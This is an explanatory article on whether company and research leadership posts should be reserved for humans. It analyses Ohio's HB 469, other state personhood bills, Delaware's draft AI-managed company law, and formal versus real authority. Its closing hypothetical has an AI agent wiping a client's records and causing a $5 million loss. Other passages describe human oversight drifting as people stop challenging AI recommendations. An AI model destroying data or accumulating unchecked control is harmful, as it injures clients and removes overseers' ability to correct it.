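# Whether senior scientific and corporate leadership roles should be reserved for humans

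## What reserving a role for people means

A reserved role is a position that only a human being may hold, under a law, a professional rule or a company's own policy. The debate over such roles concerns the top of companies and of research: chief executives, directors, laboratory heads, and principal investigators (a principal investigator is the scientist who leads a research project and answers for it to the funder and the institution). For most of history the question was idle, because nothing except a person could do these jobs. It is now a practical one. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, payments or code, hired the staff of a San Francisco shop and manages it, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The AI developer Anthropic rates its model Claude as leading 26% of the company's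 AI research and development under human supervision, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Whether a role should be reserved for people is a separate question from whether an AI system could do it. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) used language models to rate 99,157 small pieces of work drawn from a US database of occupations. One question was whether a person keeps an advantage because the work needs physical presence, interpersonal trust, tacit expert judgement, or institutional or legal authority. Better AI systems could reduce people's advantage in judgement, and perhaps in trust. But a legislature can grant legal authority to people alone, or extend it to machines, regardless of what the machines can do. Someone can therefore expect an AI system to run a company well and still want a person in the post, or expect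 it to run the company badly and still oppose a ban because the owners should be free to try it.

### Deciding, answering and representing

The holder of a senior post makes decisions, answers for them, and represents the organisation to its staff, customers, investors and the public. A human executive does all three, so people rarely have reason to separate them. Once an AI system does part of the work, an organisation can quite easily split these duties between the system and a person.

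A person can be answerable for decisions without making them. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed bankers whose customers wanted to know why an automated underwriting system had refused them a loan. The bankers had not made the decisions and could not see much of the reasoning, but they were the ones who dealt with the customers. Reserving the bankers' job for humans would have done very little beyond keeping a person for customers to complain to.

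Conversely, a manager can keep the decisions and hand over the human contact to an AI. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran workshops about AI stand-ins that deal with workers in a manager's place. Participants imagined offices in which workers met the stand-in first, or most of the time, and thought workers could take this to mean that the manager had withdrawn. On their account, a manager's legitimacy depended partly on which encounters stayed human. Because the scenarios were imagined, they are better evidence of what people expect than of what would happen in a real office.

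Representing also involves the standing to give orders. A boss may properly tell an employee what to do, but not the other way around. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) treat it as an open question whether people will, or should, extend such norms to an AI system in either role.

Reserving a role for a human may protect one of these functions but not the others. A law that requires a human to sign the annual accounts ensures that someone is answerable for them, but not that anyone has understood them. A company that promises every employee a human manager to talk to can keep that promise while software draws up the rota. Anyone arguing for reservation therefore has to specify which function it is meant to protect, and arguments that sound alike often differ on this.

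### Helping and directing

Reserving a post for a person does not by itself keep AI out of the work. The usual distinction is between assisting and directing. AI assists when it supplies analysis, drafts or options while a person sets the goal and makes the choice. Directing means setting goals, allocating people and money, and deciding what to do, stop and accept. If AI drafts three versions of a budget, it is assisting the person who directs the work by adopting one. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as when a person adopts a budget because the software ranked it first and nobody had time to look at the other two.

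Two recent classifications are attempts to describe that middle ground. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, classifies leadership arrangements by who frames the problem, who produces options, who challenges them, who redirects the work, who decides and who answers for the result. In a "pure human" arrangement, AI is left out entirely because its presence would make the outcome worse. Jadad's examples include a board chair explaining a grave decision to families after a catastrophe, and a chief executive who takes personal responsibility for the decision to close a plant and addresses the workers. In a "centaur" arrangement, which is equivalent to assistive use, a person frames the problem, directs the work and keeps final authority while AI contributes, as when the chair of an investment committee uses it to stress-test the options. The remaining arrangements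 are: "co-equal" work, where either side can change the course of the whole; the "minotaur", where AI directs the work and people handle exceptions or carry the formal accountability; and "pure AI", where involving a person would make things worse, as in high-frequency trading.

Jadad's scale applies to one decision or task at a time. This complicates rules about whole posts, since the same chief executive could be a centaur on strategy and a minotaur on capital allocation. Jadad mainly worries that as a system improves, people will challenge it less, and the arrangement will drift from centaur towards minotaur while the titles, committees and sign-offs stay the same. The framework is conceptual, and Jadad did not test it on real teams. Jadad also accepts that a decision's place on the scale may make no consistent difference to performance.

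Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 workers in the United States who already work with AI systems, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The interviews took place at their workplaces and lasted about an hour and a half each. For the healthcare workers, AI was an "assistant" that flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, while doctors made the decision and were accountable for it. For the bankers, it was an "arbiter" that approved or refused, and they explained the decision. For the management group, it was a "manager" whose schedules, allocations or recommendations became the expected course of action.

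Some of the people in that last group were managers themselves, including a recruiting director and a marketing manager, and their software only made recommendations. Lee and colleagues still classed the software as a manager, because their test was whether a worker who departs from the output has to justify it. For the doctors, overruling the software was an ordinary part of professional practice, but the recruiting director described a workplace where "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". This seems a better test than asking who gives the final approval, because an outsider can find out who has to explain themselves. It also fits a more general observation in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), that a machine's outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules although the machine does not hold authority as a human role-holder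 does.

The study included only sixteen interviews, and each role appeared mostly in one line of work, so it cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the line of work. Other evidence is scarce. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found 14 that dealt with who holds decision authority, compared with 87 on psychosocial aspects of work.

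### Formal and real authority

Economists distinguished between title and control long before AI agents existed. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority." In their opening example, an ordinary company's shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

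Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who works for her. Here the principal can be a human executive and the agent an AI system. Several projects are possible, and at first neither party can tell them apart. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal looks into the matter and learns what each project is worth with probability E. The agent does the same and succeeds with probability e. There are then three possibilities:

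- The principal knows the projects. She picks the one she likes best, and the agent's advice makes no difference.
- The principal does not know, but the agent does. The agent proposes its own favourite. She accepts, because on average that project is worth something to her (a fraction of what her own best choice would bring) and refusing would leave her with nothing.
- Neither knows, and no project goes ahead.

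The agent effectively decides in the second case, which occurs in a share (1 − E) × e of decisions. Suppose the executive is independently informed about one decision in ten (E = 0.1) and the AI system about 95 in a hundred (e = 0.95). The AI then effectively makes 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the decisions, although the executive has the right to make all of them.

The same numbers show what it would change to give the AI formal authority as well. In the model a party who holds the right but knows nothing follows the other's suggestion, so the outcomes compare like this:

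| Who knows the projects | Share of decisions | Whose choice prevails if the human holds the right | Whose choice prevails if the AI holds the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9.5% | Human's | AI's |
| Human only | 0.5% | Human's | Human's |
| AI only | 85.5% | AI's | AI's |
| Neither | 4.5% | No project | No project |

Whether a human keeps the right to decide matters only in the first row, and only when the principal and the agent would choose differently. The 9.5% figure doesn't measure how much is at stake in those decisions, which could include the most important of the year. The comparison also holds E and e fixed, whereas Aghion and Tirole were mainly interested in how they change. A principal who gives up the right has less reason to study the projects, so her share of informed decisions would probably fall further. An agent who expects the principal to overrule him puts in less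 effort, though it is unclear whether AI systems do anything comparable.

The 85.5% figure assumes that an uninformed principal accepts the proposal. Aghion and Tirole note that this follows from the particular payoffs they chose. If one of the serious candidates would lose the principal money, and the agent can prove what it knows, she can withhold approval until the agent has ruled that project out. So an executive who cannot identify the best course may still be able to block the worst one. She could also refuse everything if she trusts the system so little that she expects its preferred project to do harm. But E covers only what an executive knows independently. If all her knowledge comes from the AI's briefing, she has nothing to check the proposal against, and her true E is lower than she thinks.

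Overload lowers E because a principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. Urgency also lowers E. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report, by which time they usually have to approve it. A system that quickly produces many proposals would create overload and urgency together.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to commercial AI systems. A system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off. The vendor then holds part of the control, because its training limits what the system will recommend and customers cannot renegotiate those limits. If a system favours one option in 90% of runs under neutral wording, reversing that preference takes a shift of at least 0.51 on a standard measure of the distance between probability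 distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If it favours the option in 99% of runs, the figure is 1.61. Park also tested one open model on 20 two-way decisions, before and after the vendor's training. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave good reason to, so a director who sends a proposal back for a second look may get the same one again.

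### Where a rule can draw the line

A rule can draw the line between people and AI in at least five places, and the cases below are grouped roughly by where the line falls.

The simplest thing to reserve is the title. A statute can provide that only a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity, may serve as a director or officer. A bill in Ohio takes this approach. Compliance is easy to check because the names are on record, but a company can also comply by appointing a figurehead who holds the role while someone or something else makes the decisions.

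A rule can also apply to the legal entity by determining whether, and on what conditions, a company may have an AI agent as its manager. A draft law in Delaware does this. Such a rule can keep ordinary companies under human management while allowing an AI agent to manage a special kind of company.

Narrower rules cover a single decision. California, for example, bans employers from relying solely on an automated system's output to fire someone, with no human judgement added. This comes closer to regulating real authority than a rule about titles does, but someone has to decide how much judgement is enough, and an executive with E = 0.1 may sign off with hardly any.

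In research, the rules often reserve credit for a result for people, by limiting who may be an author, an inventor or the holder of a grant. These rules mostly determine who is accountable for the work and leave open who directed it.

The last place is setting the agenda, or deciding which questions to pursue, which projects get people and money, and when to give up on one. This is the clearest case of directing work and also the hardest to police, because agendas tend to grow out of many small proposals that someone accepted. Aghion and Tirole suggest ways to measure real authority from outside. An investigator could count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, correcting for proposals that subordinates never made because they expected a refusal, or find out whom people in the organisation try to win over. They also report a growing view among legal specialists that liability should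 take account of real authority, so that a director with few activities to watch would answer for more than a director with many.

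## Ohio's bill to bar AI from serving as officer, director or manager

Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican in the Ohio House of Representatives, introduced House Bill 469 in September 2025. The bill became known for a clause against marrying an AI system, but Section 1357.04 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also bar AI systems from serving as "officer, director, manager, or similar role within any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity". Any such appointment would be void.

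Claggett's main reason is accountability. He told Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, that courts should be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

### The text of the bill

The bill defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, and producing outputs by computation, including rules-based logic. It sets no minimum for how capable or independent the system must be, so the definition covers old, simple programs as well as AI agents.

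Section 1357.02 declares all AI systems nonsentient for all purposes under state law. It denies them legal personhood (the capacity to hold rights and duties) and says that nobody may consider them conscious or self-aware.

The bill would also bar AI systems from owning or controlling property. It attributes any assets an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation". A different company could be responsible for each, and the bill doesn't rank them. Read literally, the bill might give a pension fund's investments to the firm whose software manages them, though presumably nobody intended this.

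Under the bill, the owner or user who directed or employed an AI system is responsible for any harm it causes, and the system itself cannot be liable. The developer or manufacturer may also be liable if a defect caused the harm. Owners must supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and a label such as "aligned" does not excuse them.

The bill's definition of an owner includes anyone who creates an AI system. A developer therefore seems to be an owner too, and could be responsible for harm even without a defect, although Claggett says he does not want to blame companies whose software is correct. The official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

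Section 1357.04 carries no fine and creates no inspector, and the state's budget office expected no direct fiscal effect (Meeker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*). Its only sanction is to void the appointment, which might change little in practice. A company that named a model as chief executive would legally have no chief executive, but contracts the model had concluded could still bind the company. This is because Ohio, like nearly every other state, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract without any person reviewing it.

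### Testimony and present status

The House Technology and Innovation Committee heard the bill three times in October and November 2025. Besides Claggett, the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Committee Activity* lists two witnesses in favour, one against and two "interested parties". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the liability rules because they would stop a corporation from deploying an AI agent and then denying responsibility for the damage it caused.

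The opponent was TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms. It argued that the definition could cover any data-driven or rules-based software and that the liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. It also argued that the new rules were unnecessary because product liability law already covers negligent or defective design. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, disagreed with this last point, saying that product liability law generally excludes software because it isn't tangible property. But he also found the definition too broad, and said it would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. None of the objections that Evans reported concerned the ban on AI serving as an officer, director or manager.

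Claggett promised amendments, especially to the definition of AI. In April 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* still listed the original text as the current version. Claggett chairs the committee, and in November 2026 he said that none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators had until mid-December to pass them. Bills that don't pass by the end of the two-year session lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

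### Missouri, Oklahoma and the personhood laws

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI personhood or declare that AI is not conscious. Only some of these bills mention positions in companies.

| State | Measure | Names company posts? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | HB 469 | Yes | In House committee, November 2026 |
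| Missouri | HB 1462 (2025) and a 2026 Senate bill | Yes | Not enacted |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 | Yes | Not enacted |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | No | Passed the House, died May 2026 |
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah, Tennessee | Personhood laws | No | Enacted 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 |

Missouri's version came first and is nearly the same as Ohio's. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462 -- AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* lists the same posts and also makes AI appointments to them void. The two bills differ in how they set out when a court may "pierce the corporate veil", or hold a parent company or major stakeholder liable for what a subsidiary did. In Missouri a court could do this if, for example, someone had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary so that it couldn't pay damages. Ohio's bill lists the same grounds but says the parent is not liable unless the claimant proves one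 of them. This protective wording is surprising in a bill meant to stop people from using AI to avoid responsibility.

At a March 2026 hearing on the Missouri Senate bill, Jared Hankinson of the state's Chamber of Commerce said that unclear definitions could lead to lawsuits against businesses that develop AI tools and deter them from investing in the state (KBIA, *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, 2026). The Chamber has an interest in lighter regulation, but Scott, who supports the aim of Ohio's bill, made much the same complaint about its definition.

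Oklahoma's HB 3546 is much narrower. It would have denied personhood to AI systems, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects, without changing companies' existing personhood. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents onto it. Public Radio Tulsa reprinted the article as *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). The House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists it as dead from 14 May.

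The four enacted laws don't directly reserve company posts for humans either. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the Idaho, Utah and North Dakota laws prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A private company that calls a model its chief operating officer isn't asking the government to recognise it as a person.

Tennessee's sponsors did have companies in mind. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives as one reason for the bill. Yet the law, as FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarises it, only removes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. That keeps an AI out of a post only if another statute says that a "person" must hold it.

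### What company law already required

Many legal systems have long required company directors to be human. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires every board member to be a natural person. Section 76(3) of Germany's Stock Corporation Act limits the management board to natural persons with full legal capacity.

British law is looser. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so the others can be companies. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule that would require all directors to be natural persons, with some exceptions, but ten years later no government had brought it into force.

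The gaps are in the rules for officers and for companies other than ordinary corporations. Delaware's corporation law leaves officers' titles and duties to the company's bylaws or its board, and doesn't require officers to be natural persons. A limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form common among small American businesses and investment vehicles, need not have a board. Delaware allows any "person" to manage an LLC, and counts companies and trusts as persons. Germany, by contrast, requires the managing directors of its own limited liability company, the GmbH, to be natural persons.

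Ohio's bill would mainly add a rule for officers and for the managers of LLCs and partnerships. It is doubtful whether that rule could apply to companies formed elsewhere. The bill covers "any" legal entity, but when American courts decide who may run a company, they usually apply the law of the state where it was formed. If Delaware adopted its draft law for companies managed by an AI agent, an Ohio court would have to decide whether the agent counts as a manager in Ohio.

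### The accountability argument

People who want a human in the post usually start from the consequences a human can face. A director or officer owes the company fiduciary duties to act loyally in its interests, not let her own interests interfere, and take proper care. If she breaches them, the company can sue her, and shareholders can sometimes sue on its behalf when the board won't. A British court can disqualify her from running companies for up to fifteen years. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive of an American listed company who knowingly certifies a false financial report risks up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if she does it wilfully. Even if no court hears the case, she may lose her reputation and her next job.

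An AI system has no savings to pay damages from and can't be jailed. A company can retrain it or shut it down, but the company bears the cost. Under Ohio's bill, an AI system couldn't own property or bear liability, so if it served as an officer, director or manager, only someone else could be punished for its decisions.

The threat of punishment is supposed to give whoever holds the post a reason to find out what is going on before she signs. It also means she has to explain herself to the people she harms. American courts have extended criminal liability to executives who delegated the work. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain, over rodents in a Baltimore food warehouse. He had left sanitation to subordinates, but he had the authority to fix the problem. The same reasoning could apply to a president who left the warehouse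 to an AI agent. If the president were an AI system, prosecutors would need to find a person with that authority.

The law can hold owners and developers liable without requiring a human in the post. Ohio's bill does so in its liability sections, which would work just as well without section 1357.04. California passed a law in 2025 that reserves no posts for humans. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children*, from the governor's office, explains that under this law people who develop, alter or use AI can't escape liability by asserting that it acted autonomously. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of the state bills, argues that existing law can already hold several parties responsible where appropriate.

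This reply is convincing when it comes to harm to outsiders. Someone injured by a company's delivery robot needs a defendant with money or insurance, and having a human chief executive does little for her if the company has neither. Rules on insurance and undercapitalised subsidiaries would help her more.

It is less convincing when the victim is the company. Suppose an AI chief executive spends the firm's reserves on a worthless acquisition. Ohio's bill counts whoever deployed the system as an owner, so the company would be responsible for its own loss. Fiduciary duties address this problem by allowing the company to recover from the individual who ran it badly. In a corporation with a human board, the directors would still owe such duties and could be held responsible for choosing the system or failing to supervise it. An LLC without a board might have nobody who owes them. So the case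 for a human officer is strongest in the companies that Delaware's natural-person rule doesn't cover.

Criminal liability is harder to assess because serious offences usually require knowledge or intent, and an owner who never learned of a fraud committed through her AI system may have had neither. The same can be true of a human chief executive who signed what the system prepared. Companies also tend to indemnify and insure their directors and officers, which weakens the threat of paying damages personally.

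If the person in the post can understand the decisions well enough to object, liability gives her a reason to study them, and she may regain some real authority. Otherwise, the company has mostly hired someone to take the blame. The bankers in Lee and colleagues' study, who had to explain the software's loan refusals, were in a similar but milder position.

### Managers, scheduling software and obedient directors

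The Ohio bill is unclear about which managers it covers. "Manager" can mean someone with a recognised position in company law, such as the manager of an LLC, or, in ordinary speech, whoever runs the night shift at a warehouse. Scheduling software clearly falls within the bill's definition of AI. If it assigns shifts, approves leave and requires workers to justify any departure from the rota, it does much of a shift manager's job, and Lee and colleagues would probably classify it as a manager.

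A court would probably read the clause more narrowly. "Manager" comes after "officer" and "director", and courts often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. The bill also requires owners to supervise AI whose "outputs or recommendations" could affect people's welfare, which would make little sense if every influential system were illegal. But the clause covers AI systems that "serve as" managers as well as those a company has appointed, so a worker's lawyer could argue that the software serves as one. A definition limited to people with authority to bind the company, or to positions named in its governing documents, would remove most of the doubt.

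If a human director always votes as a model recommends, the clause almost certainly doesn't apply, because the company has appointed a person and the model has no title. An LLC could go further and require in its operating agreement that its human manager carry out whatever the model recommends. Calling the model's position a "similar role" would require "role" to cover something with no appointment, no signature and no seat at a meeting. Claggett has said that the bill is more about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions, according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026). Section 1357.04 wouldn't prevent that, because a company could embed the model in all of its decisions and appoint a human figurehead.

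Existing duties address the problem more directly. Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgment, and a director who adopts every recommendation without thinking about it risks breaching that duty, whatever the source of the advice. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts the board has selected with reasonable care. The statute calls such an expert a "person", so it's unclear whether a director could claim this protection for relying on a model alone. Neither rule stops a director from using AI, but they require her to think about its advice, though a court usually checks this only after things have gone wrong.

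### Shadow and de facto directors

Company law also covers people who run a company without formally holding office. In Britain, a de facto director is someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. A shadow director is someone whose directions or instructions the board is accustomed to following. For example, a retired founder who calls the board before each meeting and always gets his way could be a shadow director.

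An AI model that the board always obeys is not legally a shadow director, though it closely resembles one, because the definition requires a person and an AI system isn't one in law. Even if a court interpreted "person" to include AI, it would have nobody to disqualify and no assets to recover. Ohio's declaration that AI is not a person would make the exclusion even clearer.

The supplier is a legal person, so it is the more plausible target. English courts have accepted that advice can amount to direction, and that a shadow director need not control all of a company's affairs. Park argues that a supplier's training limits what a model will recommend, which suggests that the supplier has some influence over every board using the model. But general influence over thousands of customers is very different from instructing a particular board. The supplier normally doesn't know which acquisition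 the directors are considering, and the company writes the prompts. British law also doesn't treat people as shadow directors if the board follows their advice only because they give it in a professional capacity, and a supplier would surely try to rely on that exception.

A supplier that configured the system for one company, monitored its recommendations and pressed the board to accept them would face a greater risk of liability. So would a founder or major investor who controlled the model's instructions and used it to pass orders to the directors. A court could hold either of them liable for steering the company through the model without having to decide the status of AI.

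De facto directorship also applies poorly to a supplier's employees. *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v Holland* (2010) concerned a man who directed a company that was the only director of other companies. A majority of the UK Supreme Court held that doing his job at the first company did not by itself make him a de facto director of the others. An engineer who maintains a model for her employer is even less involved in directing the companies that use it. Delaware has no general shadow-director statute. Its courts do impose fiduciary duties on shareholders who control a company, but a software supplier usually owns no shares in its customers.

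### Whether the ban needs the claim of nonsentience

The ban on company posts would work without the declaration that AI is nonsentient. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, compare the bill's marriage clause with the law on animals, which prevents people from marrying animals without denying that animals have feelings. Similarly, under section 1357.04, a court would not need a theory of consciousness to find that a company had appointed software as its treasurer.

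Sentience would be a strange qualification for these posts. Companies aren't sentient, but they can be directors in Britain and manage LLCs in Delaware. Sentient animals such as dogs can't hold either post. Scott suggested that the bill should refer to consciousness instead, because people don't regard sentient animals as rational decision makers. But young children are conscious, and British law sets a minimum age of 16 for directors. The relevant questions are whether the holder can understand the duties, carry them out and answer for them.

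Claggett has a religious reason for the declaration. He told Evans that human beings bear the image of God and that a machine can't, however well it imitates them. People who share this view may think the law should record it, but for everyone else, the bill would have the legislature decide a disputed question of fact for all future systems. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. It also says that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It objects that the state laws and bills have no expiry date or procedure for scientific review, and proposes a ten-year limit or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

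Legislatures can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it says they close the question permanently. But repeal takes votes and time, and until it happened, courts and agencies would have to treat AI as nonsentient whatever the evidence showed.

If some AI systems turned out to have moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake, they might have a claim not to be mistreated. That wouldn't give them a claim to become chief executive, because nobody has a right to that job merely by being capable of suffering. But excluding them from such roles would need a better justification than that they are tools. Accountability could be one, as long as the law had no workable way to sanction an AI system or make it pay damages.

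Moral status might weaken that justification as well. A system with interests has something to lose, so punishment could matter to it, particularly if the law also allowed it to hold property. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* cites some scholars who think corporate-style personhood may be needed to give AI agents incentives to behave safely, but notes that it could also let them accumulate resources and power. Disqualification would still be awkward to enforce against a system that can be copied under another name. If an AI system could suffer, a company that kept it working in a management post without pay or any way to resign might be wronging it. A ban on AI managers would then partly protect the AI system, a reason Claggett has not given for his bill.

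## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI agent

A draft law in Delaware would create a type of company, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose manager has to be an AI agent. Ohio's bill, by contrast, would void the appointment of an AI system as a company's manager.

The project began with a resolution that Delaware's legislature passed in 2025. According to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the commission then formed a subcommittee to design a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents in corporate governance. A regulatory sandbox temporarily suspends some of the usual rules so that firms can try out a product under supervision. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, set up a group to work on the structure, and John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the principal drafter.

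The 2 June 2026 version of the draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), listed no sponsor. The draft is on hold until the legislature returns in January 2027, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken. Because the draft would impose a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

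### Who controls an AIC

An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member. Under the draft's company chapter, the member can be an individual, a Delaware company or a Delaware trust. During the trial, however, only an "entity" can apply, and the draft defines "entity" to exclude individuals.

The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, decides autonomously and acts on "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". This is much narrower than Ohio's definition of AI. If an AIC loses its agent, the member must run the company and appoint another agent within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has gone 30 days without an agent.

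The member keeps considerable formal authority. It sets the AIC's statement of purpose, which determines what business the company may do. It can also alter the agent's training and abilities, read any record and dissolve the company at any time. The agent manages the rest. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file lawsuits, but section 81-702 of the draft allows only the member to sue in the AIC's name. The member's real authority would depend on how closely it follows the business, and the definition of an AI agent assumes that nobody routinely supervises the agent.

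The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which in principle is an improvement on an LLC where nobody owes those duties. But only the member can enforce the AIC's rights in court, so if the member breached its duties, it would have to sue itself. A later owner or a bankruptcy trustee might sue instead.

The draft also reserves one minor role for a person. Every AIC needs a registered agent, a business in Delaware that accepts legal papers on its behalf. That business must have a human officer, director or managing agent who is generally at the office during working hours.

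### Capital, knowledge and records

The member has to put in enough cash, or assets quickly convertible to cash, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", meaning that it can keep operating, can pay its debts as they fall due and has enough capital for its line of business. The AIC's assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash. The draft gives no figure for the minimum.

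Courts usually work out what a company knew or intended from what its people knew or intended, but an AIC may have no people. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

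For an agent built on a large language model, the presumption about knowledge is very broad. If the training data included a safety notice about a solvent, the AIC would be presumed to know of the danger even if the agent never recalled the notice when it ordered the solvent. The draft doesn't explain what evidence would rebut either presumption. Neither presumption covers the member, so they would help an injured party win a judgment against the AIC but would not add money to pay it.

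The agent must document every action in a signed record. In the sandbox, records include all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The member has to keep them for at least two years after the trial and show them to the state on request.

Fasken reports that an AIC's software must also contain encoded limits on what it may do, and must check each activity against them in advance. The Innovation Attorney similarly writes in the newsletter *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that an agent's contract binds the company only if a compliance system can prove that the agent acted within its authority. The June draft contains neither rule. It requires the agent to follow the operating agreement, which governs relations between the member and the AIC, but does not specify how. The state could still make encoded limits a condition of entry. However, a rule that voided unauthorised contracts could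 leave a supplier who had already delivered with nobody obliged to pay.

### The sandbox

A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. The voting members would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI commission, two lawyers, two people with experience of AI, and two people of the Secretary's choosing. Four legislators would attend without a vote. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and applicants could not appeal. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, would hear disputes over the AICs' transactions, and appeals from that court go to the Supreme Court, where the Chief Justice presides.

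Applicants can ask for exemptions from state laws and licensing rules, but the agency that administers a rule can refuse. These exemptions could affect other roles reserved for humans. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a Delaware law that took effect in April 2026 bars nonhuman entities from holding a licence as a doctor or nurse. A company could apply for an exemption from that law, but the licensing authorities would almost certainly refuse.

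Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that Delaware doesn't endorse the business, when the test will end and where to complain. Read literally, the draft also excludes individual customers from tests, because an AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which has to be an entity. A shop that sells to the public, such as the AI-managed one in San Francisco, would not qualify.

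Banking is the only line of business the draft rules out. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled and conceded that it could, but said he didn't believe any company would do that. The committee could turn down such an application, so what AICs are allowed to do depends heavily on its judgment.

Each test can last up to 24 months, the sandbox closes 30 months after it opens, and the law expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. The administrator can stop a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved. Applicants must swear that they are technically able to shut down their agent.

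### Who pays for a $5 million loss

Suppose a Delaware logistics firm owns an AIC that looks after other companies' data. The AIC has $1 million in cash, no debts and no insurance, and the Secretary of State has set its minimum capital at $500,000. The agent wipes a client's records, and a court orders the AIC to pay $5 million.

The AIC pays its $1 million, and the client seeks the other $4 million from the logistics firm. Under section 81-303, a member doesn't owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. If the AIC had adequate capital when the agent acted, the client also can't win just by showing that the AIC was the firm's instrument, or by relying on agency law, which often makes a business liable for what others do on its behalf.

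The AIC met the numerical tests when the agent wiped the records, because it had twice the minimum capital and owed nothing. The client's lawyers would probably argue that it failed the vaguer requirement of sufficient capital for the business, because $1 million is too little for a company that can destroy $5 million worth of data. Even if they won that argument, they would have to prove that the AIC was the firm's instrument or that agency law applied.

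The firm would also be liable if it had used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or had let the AIC do business that it should have known was outside the statement of purpose. The firm did none of these things here, but the draft still holds members responsible for their own conduct, so the client could claim that the firm was careless in choosing or training the agent.

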